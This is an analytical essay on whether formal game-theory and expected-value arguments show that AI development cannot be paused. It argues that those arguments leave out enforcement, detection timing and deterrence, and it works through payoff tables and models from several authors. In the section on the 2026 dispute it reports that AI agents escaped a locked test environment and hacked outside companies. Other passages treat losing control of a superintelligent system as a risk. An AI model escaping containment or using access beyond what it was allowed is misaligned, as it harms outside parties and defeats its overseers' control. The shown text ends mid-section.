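# Why formal arguments that AI development cannot be stopped tend to omit enforcement and deterrence

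## What "AI cannot be stopped" claims, and the game theory it uses

In debates over AI, an impossibility argument claims that restraint on the most capable systems cannot happen or cannot last, because building them is the rational choice for each company or state that can. Restraint means stopping or slowing the development of more capable AI, whether one actor does it alone or several do it together. The arguments take their form from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, or from calculations that multiply a very large gain by its probability. A common version comes from people who would like development to stop but think it can't.

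Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against a treaty in *Situational Awareness* (2024), in a passage that a philosophy teacher quotes at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In his view, two governments that understood AI well enough to take its dangers seriously would also see the military and economic stakes, and would know that falling a few months behind might be permanent. "Breakout", a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back, would therefore be "too easy", and any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable". His argument concerns a tight race in the early phase of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and he calls the odds of a good enough agreement slim but does not rule one out.

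In a 2026 post on X, Hunter Ash argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which a country can own without firing and which fear of retaliation keeps both sides from using. With AI, Ash wrote, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with, so if its rival builds in secret and the system obeys its makers, the rival has won. Ash added that compliance with any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce, but left that subject for another post. This is a major omission, because whether a rival could build in secret is a question about enforcement.

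The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gave a plainer version of this argument in reply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the institute noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

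### The dispute in late 2026

In 2026 critics used the argument against a specific proposal to slow AI development. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading AI companies, eventually 1,386 of them, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety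 standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay, though Hassabis said the details needed work, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, in a reply that Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*. Critics answered that rivals would press ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, spent the day promoting the view that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, in remarks relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'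 is not real conflict*. Amodei had already partly agreed, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

### Three claims in one phrase

"AI cannot be stopped" may mean that no company or state will stop while the others continue, that an agreement to stop would break down even if everyone signed it, or that no authority could suppress AI development, whatever laws it passed. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

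Whether anyone will stop alone depends on what an actor loses by standing aside and how actors in that position have behaved. The institute's point about Alibaba is relevant evidence. The open letter's signatories also concede the pressure, and attribute it to both companies and countries. But the companies' record in 2026 fits the claim slightly less well. Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve its successor. These delays were short and neither company stopped, so they count only against the strong version of the claim, that competition leaves no room for any pause.

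Whether an agreement would hold depends on how much a party gains by cheating, how long it can cheat before the others notice, and what they can do then. Aschenbrenner's passage gives a reason to think the gain would be very large, but on detection and response it offers little beyond the words "too easy" and a comparison with climate treaties. Someone can accept that nobody will stop alone and still think an agreement could work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, takes this view in a comment on the open letter, writing that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally and so "we must coordinate to slow down the race." The institute's objection to a unilateral moratorium does not apply to a joint one.

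The claim that no authority could suppress AI development is about policing. Supporting it would take evidence on how visible frontier AI development is, whether a government can cut off the resources it needs, whether penalties reach the people who would continue despite a ban, and how earlier bans on lucrative activities have fared. Game theory doesn't provide this evidence, and using a model with two rivals and no government means assuming from the start that no authority could stop them.

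Much also depends on whether the claim is that AI development cannot be stopped permanently, paused, or even slowed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph asks the industry to slow down. These positions are consistent, because a permanent stop has to hold indefinitely against every later entrant, while a country with a lead can slow down for a limited time without anyone else's consent. How much slowing a lead allows is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research, and that this advantage looks large enough to allow a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the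 risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. Lifland would pause now, negotiate with China, and resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. An argument that a permanent ban is impossible may not rule out either a limited slowdown or Lifland's pause.

### The game theory

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Take a company deciding whether to build, with invented numbers:

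| Result of building | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the race | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Loses to a rival | 0.6 | −10 | −6 |
| Causes a disaster | 0.1 | −100 | −10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 14 |

If staying out is worth 0, the company does better to build. The 100 in the first row is the value an actor expects from being first to build a decisive AI system. The table leaves out the chance of getting caught. If inspectors had a one in five chance of catching the company, and the penalty subtracted 100 from its payoff whatever else happened, the total would fall by 20, to −6, and the company would do better to stay out.

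A dominant strategy is a choice that pays more than the alternatives whatever the other players do. One player's payoffs are enough to show it:

| Company's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 1 |

The company's payoff from building is 5 rather than 3 in the left column, where its rival does not build, and 1 rather than 0 in the right column, where its rival builds. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does. To call racing dominant is to accept both comparisons. The second is fairly easy to believe, but the first requires that an actor would still prefer to build, despite the dangers, when it is sure that nobody else is building.

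A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. With numbers added, and your payoff first in each cell:

| | Friend goes to shop A | Friend goes to shop B |
|---|---|---|
| You go to shop A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| You go to shop B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

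Both friends going to shop A is an equilibrium, and so is both going to shop B. Neither friend has a dominant strategy, and the table doesn't determine which shop they will end up in. In an equilibrium, neither friend can do better by switching shops alone, but that doesn't mean they will reach it.

In a prisoner's dilemma each player does best to defect, though both would prefer that both cooperate. The author of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the building of nuclear weapons as an example. Building costs 1, and a state that has the weapons while its opponent does not can take 2 from it:

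| | Other state refrains | Other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Build | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building is the dominant strategy for both states, so both build, bear the burden of building and gain nothing. An unenforced promise not to build would not help, because each state would break it even if it were certain the other would keep it.

A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. The same author finds this structure in the firing of nuclear weapons, on the assumption that a first strike weakens the enemy's power to retaliate without removing it:

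| | Other state refrains | Other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Strike | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A state does better to refrain if it expects peace (0 rather than −2) and to strike if it expects an attack (−4 rather than −5). So there are two equilibria, and both states prefer the peaceful one. To reach it, they need assurance about each other, but punishment isn't strictly necessary, so it matters a good deal which of the two games describes AI. Ash in effect treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The essay argues in reply that a much lower risk can make it a stag hunt.

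These games last a single round. If players instead meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and care enough about the future, they can sustain as an equilibrium almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself if the others worked against it. Economists call this result the folk theorem. One such outcome is steady cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects gains once but loses in later rounds when the other retaliates.

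Whether AI development repeats in the required way is disputed, because a decisive winner might end the game, but Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a related model. Two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance, and whenever the leader is ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and both race forever after any departure from it. Unless the risk is so high that the threat to race is no longer credible, this strategy sustains permanent restraint exactly when each firm earns at least as much from safe pacing as from mutual racing. When the risk is low, mutual racing earns more, so the firms race.

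### Who could hold the players to it

Impossibility arguments tend to overlook that companies are subject to a government and states are not. In the common phrase "if we don't build it, they will", "they" may be a domestic competitor or China. A government can change a company's payoffs by law, and can inspect, fine or close the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the general point that regulation shapes market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. A prisoner's dilemma among companies in one country is therefore as much an argument for a law as it is for the view that restraint is hopeless. Amodei asks governments to require of other companies what Anthropic has promised, and notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

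States, unlike companies, have no higher authority to enforce agreements between them. Their agreements must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state complies because it is in its interest to do so. Fear between states can also block restraints on companies that a government could enforce. Congress could impose a moratorium on American companies, but Johnson's reason for not doing so is China.

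Detection is the discovery of a violation, and the detection probability is the chance of discovering it before it has succeeded. A sanction is any penalty imposed on a detected violator, from fines and prison to trade measures, sabotage or a resumed race. Enforcement is detection together with the response, which may include stopping the project as well as punishing the violator. Deterrence occurs when the prospect of enforcement prevents an act by making its expected losses exceed its expected gains. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It exposes cheating, but it also gives honest parties reassurance, which is most of what they need in a stag hunt.

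Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how a sanction can exist and still fail. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks the agreement then races at full speed while the other keeps to the safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is a year, the cheating firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival responds. The rival then races, as it threatened to, but the lead remains. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh see a use for evaluators inside the companies because they would shorten the delay. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response no longer helps, and detection after that window closes does not deter cheating.

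Norm internalization requires none of this. People internalize a norm when they come to refuse an act because they think it is wrong, even if it would benefit them and go unpunished. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from prudence. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. That may express a norm, but a company that only feared for its own survival would have reason to make the same promise.

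## Expected-value arguments: no penalty, a late penalty, and a prize too large to outweigh

In a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, Mira Kennard called halting AI development "a technophysical and sociophysical impossibility" and supported this with a calculation. In the model, two companies each decide whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A company that pursues AGI may succeed and collect a reward, fail and take a loss, or come second and take a different loss. Kennard concluded that pursuing AGI is the best decision as long as the reward is positive and exceeds the expected loss from coming second. Kennard also argued that research makes success look more likely, so companies do more of it as AGI appears closer, and that a moratorium "just forces development underground."

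### A prize and no penalty

The formulas below are reconstructions from Kennard's verbal definitions, and for simplicity they omit the cost of coming second. Let R be the prize, p the chance of success and c the cost of failure. Then:

value of building = pR − (1 − p)c

With a prize of 100, a success chance of 0.3 and a loss of 10 from failure, building is worth 30 − 7 = 23. Staying out is worth 0, so the company builds. A prize of 20 would leave the company with an expected loss of 1, so a positive prize alone isn't enough to make building worthwhile. But few people who make this argument think the prize is small.

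Brendan Long objected in the comments that the argument, if it worked, would show that nobody can prevent any act that has a reward and a cost of failure. Yet people pass up such acts all the time. The formula gives the same result for a burglar with a valuable target and a fair chance of success as it does for an AI company. AI development may still be impossible to stop, but the formula gives no reason to think so, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Long also objected that the formula has no term for the cost of getting caught.

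Kennard made two replies to the objection that the argument proves too much. The first was that the argument concerned companies, whose rewards convert more directly into money than a person's do. This doesn't help much, since companies also forgo profitable crimes. The second was that ordinary criminal law tries to reduce the rate of an offence, whereas a ban on AGI has to prevent it altogether, because what matters is who builds it first. This reply is stronger. If ten groups could each build AGI, and a law independently stopped each of them with 95 percent reliability, the chance that at least one would build it is still about 40 percent. But that concerns how reliable enforcement must be and how many groups are able to build AGI, and it does not support the original conclusion that building is the best choice for every company.

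A formula without a penalty accurately describes some current arrangements. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's economic model, these terms leave each company's gain from speeding up unchanged, so the accord fails to slow the race. How companies behave under such an accord is weak evidence about how they would behave under a law with penalties.

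### A penalty that arrives too late

Kennard accepted that leaving out the cost of getting caught was a significant oversight, and revised the formula. The new version has a probability that the government detects the project, d, and a penalty, F. But Kennard charged the penalty only to projects that fail, on the assumption that a company which succeeds in creating AGI has in effect made the law void:

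value of building = pR − (1 − p)(c + dF)

With a detection probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 40, building is now worth 30 − 0.7 × 30 = 9. (If the penalty replaces the ordinary cost of failure instead of adding to it, the value is 12.5.) The company still builds, and Kennard took this to mean that the original conclusion still held.

Suppose instead that the government finds the project while it is under way and closes it. A company in that position pays the penalty and never gets its chance at the prize:

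value of building = (1 − d)(pR − (1 − p)c) − dF

| When the government acts | Calculation | Value of building |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 | 23 |
| Only after the project has failed | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × (10 + 0.5 × 40) | 9 |
| Before the project can succeed | 0.5 × 23 − 0.5 × 40 | −8.5 |

The last two rows have the same prize, penalty and detection probability, but the difference in timing reverses the decision. In practice, some detections would come early and some late. With these numbers, the value of building falls steadily from 9 to −8.5 as the share of early detections rises, reaching zero when just over half come before success. Inspectors also get more chances to find a project the longer it runs.

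The two formulas differ most when success is likely. If the penalty falls only on failures, the amount needed to deter the company rises from about 66 when the chance of success is 0.3 to 1,780 when it is 0.9. No penalty would deter a company certain of success, since it would never have to pay. If detection ends the project first, the penalty needed rises only from 23 to 89, and a penalty just above 100 deters even a company certain that it would otherwise succeed. Kennard is therefore right that a law which punishes only failure becomes less effective as AGI approaches, but a law that stops projects early keeps most of its deterrent effect.

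The premise that success voids the law holds for coups, because the winners control the courts that would have tried them. States respond by making conspiracy a crime and arresting plotters before they act. For AI, the premise requires a system powerful enough to overcome the state, or at least one that the state wants so badly that it forgives the company. The second seems more realistic in a race between countries. If the system were only very profitable, the government could still reach the company's staff, data centres and bank accounts.

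The premise also matters less than it seems to. Suppose the law remains in force after a project succeeds, and the government fines successful projects as often as failed ones but lets them keep the prize. Building is then worth 3, so the company still builds. If the government also confiscates the prize from the successful projects it catches, building is worth −12. Losing the prize is enough to deter this company, whether the government takes it away afterwards or prevents the company from reaching it. A fine alone does little to deter a company pursuing a large prize, even where the law remains in force.

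### A penalty that supposedly cannot matter

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026), another LessWrong post, includes a penalty from the start. It lists four conditions for a pause: the contest between rivals must continue indefinitely, so that a cheat has future cooperation to lose; rivals must be able to verify compliance; pausing must be the rational choice under decision theory; and uncertainty must favour caution. The author thinks none of these conditions holds, and argues that pausing would not be the rational choice even if the first two did.

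That argument compares the value of being the only party with superintelligence, which the author calls astronomically large but finite, with the status quo and with the penalty for getting caught, such as sanctions or military strikes. It also includes the probabilities that an adversary secretly defects and that the defection succeeds. The author says nobody can know these probabilities, so an actor can't calculate an expected value and should use the minimax regret rule instead.

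Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. A "state of nature" is one way the world might be, as far as the person deciding knows. The regret of an action in a given state is the gap between its payoff there and the best payoff that any available action would have brought. The rule is to find each action's largest regret across all the states and choose the action for which that figure is smallest. If w(c, s) is the payoff of action c in state s, the rule picks the c that minimises

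max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

where d ranges over all the available actions. No probabilities appear in it.

Take a prize of 1,000, a penalty of 50 and a status quo worth 0. For simplicity, let coming second also be worth 0; a lower value would only strengthen the post's conclusion. The entries in this table are regrets:

| | Building would succeed | Building would end in capture | Largest regret |
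|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Build | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A state that pauses when it could have won ends up 1,000 worse off than if it had built, while a state that builds and gets caught ends up only 50 worse off than if it had paused. The rule therefore favours building, as it will for any penalty smaller than the prize. The author concedes in a footnote that this is contestable if the penalty is "a nuclear war or something terrible".

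The author describes pausing as "robustly dominated", but the table does not show this, because building does worse than pausing when the builder gets caught. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that people should discard dominated actions, but no agreement on how to choose among the rest. They describe minimax regret as one of several reasonable rules, which also include maximising expected value and choosing the action with the best worst case. In this table, the last rule favours pausing, because the worst result is 0 for pausing and −50 for building.

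Minimax regret also ignores the quality of enforcement. If inspectors catch 99 percent of secret projects instead of 1 percent, the table stays the same, because success and capture both remain possible. An expected-value calculation does depend on the chance of capture. Suppose a secret project wins 1,000 unless inspectors stop it first, in which case the builder loses 50. Building is then worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below about 95 percent. Deterrence requires such a high capture rate because the prize is so much larger than the penalty. Inspectors could in principle achieve that rate, and they would then stop most of the projects they failed to deter.

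The author lets each of the two probabilities lie anywhere within a range, and the table shows the extreme case in which both ranges extend to certainty. Narrower ranges can change the answer. If the regret of pausing is the prize multiplied by both probabilities, as the post's definitions suggest, and each probability is at most 0.2, then the regret of pausing is at most 40, which is less than the 50 a captured builder would regret. The argument therefore depends on the claim that evidence cannot narrow the ranges.

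The same author defends that claim in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*. Evidence narrows a probability when competing theories predict different observations. Astronomers can closely estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because data on orbits bear directly on it. But a theory on which AI will cause a catastrophe and a theory on which it won't may both fit every uneventful year so far, so those years don't change the odds between them. People who hold different theories may even interpret the same event in opposite ways. If a new model finds many security flaws, one person takes this as evidence that capabilities are outpacing control, while another takes it as a warning that will prompt governments to act.

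This is a reasonable worry about estimates of AI catastrophe, but a less convincing one about cheating by a rival. Governments have experience of secret weapons programmes and broken treaties, and can look for specific signs of them. The author replies that forbidden AI research can look exactly like permitted research until it succeeds. That is a claim about what inspectors can see, and the argument from minimax regret was supposed to work without such claims. If rivals could verify compliance, they could narrow the probability of secret defection. The companion essay also suggests a general way around the problem, which is to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move people's estimates.

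### A winner that loses control

A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objected that the winner might be the AI, with humanity extinct or permanently without power. A state that defects may then end up worse off than if it had paused. The commenter added that a pause gives people time to reduce this danger. To include it in the table, let a builder that loses control of its system receive −1,500, and assume for now that nobody else would have built one:

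| | Building would succeed | Building would end in capture | Builder would lose control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Build | 0 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Minimax regret now favours pausing. The penalty has not changed and still makes no difference. Dominitz and Manski warn that the recommended action can change markedly with the list of states, and that an unrealistically short list can make an action look dominated when it is not. According to the post, the argument takes extinction seriously. If so, it must include the extra column, because its own rule admits any possibility that nobody can exclude.

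The change also undermines the post's claim that uncertainty works against caution. In the post, a state that pauses risks its sovereignty without knowing how likely it is that its adversary is cheating. Each step of progress makes defection easier, and because everyone knows this, the incentive to defect later becomes an incentive to defect now. But a state that builds risks at least as much without knowing how likely it is to keep control.

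Replying to the commenter, the author agreed that the prize becomes a lottery if the winner might face devastation, but thought that this made a pause harder to defend. Observers could not tell whether a state that had paused was using its computers for safety research or to defect. Limits on chip factories and data centres would be easier to check, but a breakthrough might let someone reach a dangerous level of capability with less computing power. These objections concern verification and do not change the ranking in the table. The author also doubted that more time would produce agreement about safety, which, if correct, removes much of the benefit of waiting. The most troubling point was that those who break a pause will tend to be those who care least about safety.

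Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal reason to doubt that the danger restrains anyone. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be the prize, which goes entirely to the first to deploy, π the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of disaster to each player and I the cost of the investment. In this winner-takes-all case the payoffs are:

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

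the other player: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. With a prize of 1,000, an even chance of safety, a disaster cost of 1,500 and an investment of 10, the first to deploy expects to lose 260 and the other expects to lose 750, so deploying first is better by 490. If the disaster cost rises to 15,000, both players are far worse off, but the difference is still 490. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 20 to 1,520, and a worse disaster widens it.

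Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately with the same risk, so the waiting player loses 750. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −260. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. Tan's model is a serious argument against expecting fear alone to stop a state whose rival will build regardless, but it does not show that an agreement or a police force able to stop the rival would fail.

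A player's choice may also affect the danger, in which case the disaster term does not fully cancel. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses puts safety first but may still win, and its victory is then safe. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose that two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and superintelligence is almost certainly possible. The model then implies that a state should pause even while its rival races if it thinks losing control would be about nine times as bad as winning would be good. People who expect extinction may well accept that ratio, but governments focused on their rivals may not. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

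Each side has more incentive to build if it believes it is the safer one. If a reckless rival is about to build a system and lose control of it, and winning first is the only way to prevent this, then pausing brings −1,500 and building brings 1,000, a regret of 2,500 for the state that paused. Adding this case to the table makes minimax regret favour building again. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the feared disaster. So the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

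That conclusion assumes that pausing means doing nothing about the rival. Suppose a state could also pause, watch its rivals and shut down any secret project, which lowers its payoff by 20. If this always works, its largest regret is 1,020, compared with 1,500 for building and 2,500 for simply pausing. But if the list of cases includes one where it fails against the reckless rival, its largest regret rises to 2,520 and building is again the favoured choice. This would be true even if the chance of failure were one in a million. Minimax regret doesn't take probabilities into account, so it is a poor tool for deciding whether enforcement could work.

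When outcomes are given probabilities, the danger of losing control and the threat of a penalty reinforce each other. Suppose again that the prize is 1,000, the penalty is 50, and nobody else will build. If a builder that escapes capture is certain to keep control, deterrence requires about a 95 percent chance of capture. If the builder sees a 20 percent risk of losing control, with a loss of 1,500, the required chance falls to about 91 percent. At a 35 percent risk it falls to about 71 percent, and above 40 percent a rational builder would stop without any enforcement. Evidence that raises the perceived danger can therefore make an otherwise inadequate inspection system sufficient. If the builder expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway, Tan's cancellation applies and the danger adds much less to deterrence.

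### Infinite and very large prizes

*The Jackpot Jinx* (2025), an earlier essay by the same author, responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would threaten to sabotage one another's destabilizing AI projects. In the essay's payoff table, a state can develop AI moderately, pursue superintelligence aggressively or attack its rival's project, and a state that wins superintelligence receives a potentially infinite payoff. The author concluded that this possibility makes aggressive pursuit better than moderation, and that sabotage is too weak a threat because it only delays or degrades a project.

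An infinite prize makes any finite penalty irrelevant, but only because it makes almost everything else irrelevant too. Any chance of an infinite prize, however small, has infinite expected value, so a project with a one in a billion chance of success is worth as much as one that is nearly certain to succeed. Pausing for fifty years also has infinite expected value if a state keeps some chance of winning afterwards, so the calculation gives it no reason to prefer building now. And if extinction counts as an infinite loss, a project that might lead to either the prize or extinction has no defined expected value.

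The author has since withdrawn this step, and in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* calls the use of infinite payoffs an error. The post mentions Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worth it. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation.

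Replacing infinity with an astronomically large number makes the sums well defined but leaves most of the difficulty. If the prize is a million, the penalty is 50, and an uncaught builder is sure to win, deterrence requires inspectors to stop more than 99.995 percent of projects. A builder who values the prize that highly will practically ignore the penalty and try whenever they can, so restraint depends on stopping the project. It doesn't follow that real companies or governments have such valuations. The claim that superintelligence would be worth a million times the status quo is about the technology, and showing that a board or a cabinet would risk everything for it takes a further argument.

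Whatever makes the prize astronomical also tends to make the loss astronomical. If superintelligence is so valuable because it decides the whole future, losing control of it means losing that future. When both figures are enormous, ordinary penalties barely affect the calculation, and the decision depends on the odds of keeping control. A very large prize is therefore not in itself a reason to build. For example, if the loss is one and a half times the prize, a builder with no rival needs better than a 60 percent chance of keeping control, whether the prize is a thousand or a trillion.

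The figure of 1,000 may also overstate what a state gives up by pausing. If two states pause together and each expects an even chance at the same prize later, each gives up about 500 by not winning now, plus whatever it loses through the delay. If the later attempt is also safer, each gives up less. The post counts the full prize as lost because in its worst case the rival wins during the pause.

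Another response to the size of the prize is to make winning worth less. The post's author tentatively suggests joint development by American and Chinese firms, so that no single country crosses the threshold alone. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser closes the suicide region, as does a sufficiently large liability that falls only on the player that deployed. In the example above, an expected charge of more than 490 on the first to deploy would make waiting the better choice. The liability works because a player incurs it only by deploying, whereas it could suffer the disaster whichever player deploys. Nobody could collect the liability after an extinction. Tan argues that it would still deter unsafe deployment beforehand, but this is doubtful unless the authorities collect the money in advance or can stop the deployment.

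Gan estimates how much the contest for the prize contributes to racing. In an illustrative model, three competing companies move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize, while each company still ignores the danger it imposes on the others, closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, it closes 69 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about the danger and the companies' speed, and on removing the contest before the other incentive to race. In the model, companies also slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes every finding immediately, since none can then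 get ahead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

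## Prisoner's dilemma arguments and the replies that change the payoffs

The expected-value arguments are about whether a single actor gains by building AI, and they treat its rival mainly as a source of risk. A prisoner's dilemma argument also includes a prediction of what the rival will do, and its conclusion is that both sides will build AI although both would prefer that neither did. Most replies accept this reasoning but dispute the payoffs.

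Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled competing teams choosing how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, both competition and knowing too much about a rival's progress push teams in the model to skimp on safety. In the model, a disaster is never worse than complete subordination to the winner. In later models it can be worse, and much of the case for restraint comes from that change.

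### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between baseline and accelerated development. Accelerating means shifting resources away from reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is between 0 and 0.5. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

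Suppose the rival stays at baseline. A country then expects:

baseline: 0.5A + 0.5B

accelerated: (1 − x)A + xB − c

If the rival does not accelerate, the country's gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and accelerating is the best reply as long as coming first is worth more than coming second. The type of game therefore depends on the case where the rival does not accelerate. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

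With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's payoffs on either side of it:

| Country's choice | Shared cost | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Baseline | 25 | 60 | 19 |
| Accelerate | 25 | 51 | 35 |

The line also depends on how much accelerating improves a country's odds and how much the second country gets. If accelerating barely improves the odds, so that x is 0.45, the line falls to 4. If the second country gets 60 instead of 20, it falls to 8. In both cases a shared cost of 10 is enough to make mutual baseline development stable.

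The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so neither country can choose not to build. Baseline development means building carefully, without the cost c. When both countries choose it, they have agreed to race carefully. A moratorium is not among the choices, so the model can't show that one is impossible. Abraham and colleagues list the guaranteed arrival of AGI among the assumptions that later work could relax.

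In a repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary progress. Suppose both start at baseline and both accelerate for good once either has done so. If a round without AGI pays the same whatever the countries do, the report's formulas imply that restraint holds when

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B)

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. A country that cheats benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it brings the danger on permanently. In the example with a shared cost of 10, which was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, restraint now holds as long as h is below 62.5 percent. If h is 10 percent, a shared cost of 1.6 is enough.

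A round in this game represents the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Faster detection shortens the round, which lowers the chance that the cheater wins before others respond. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant, but if it rises as the technology advances, the same formula implies that the temptation to cheat rises too, so an agreement could hold for years and then fail. Restraint is also harder if accelerating brings greater benefits in the meantime, as it might for a country selling AI services.

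### How dangerous building has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* does allow both sides not to build. Let W be the value of winning, q the chance that the winner loses control of its system, and D the size of the loss that everyone then suffers. Losing to a rival that keeps control costs W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds, both get 0. The other payoffs are:

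building alone: (1 − q)W − qD

pausing while the rival builds: −(1 − q)W − qD

both building: −qD

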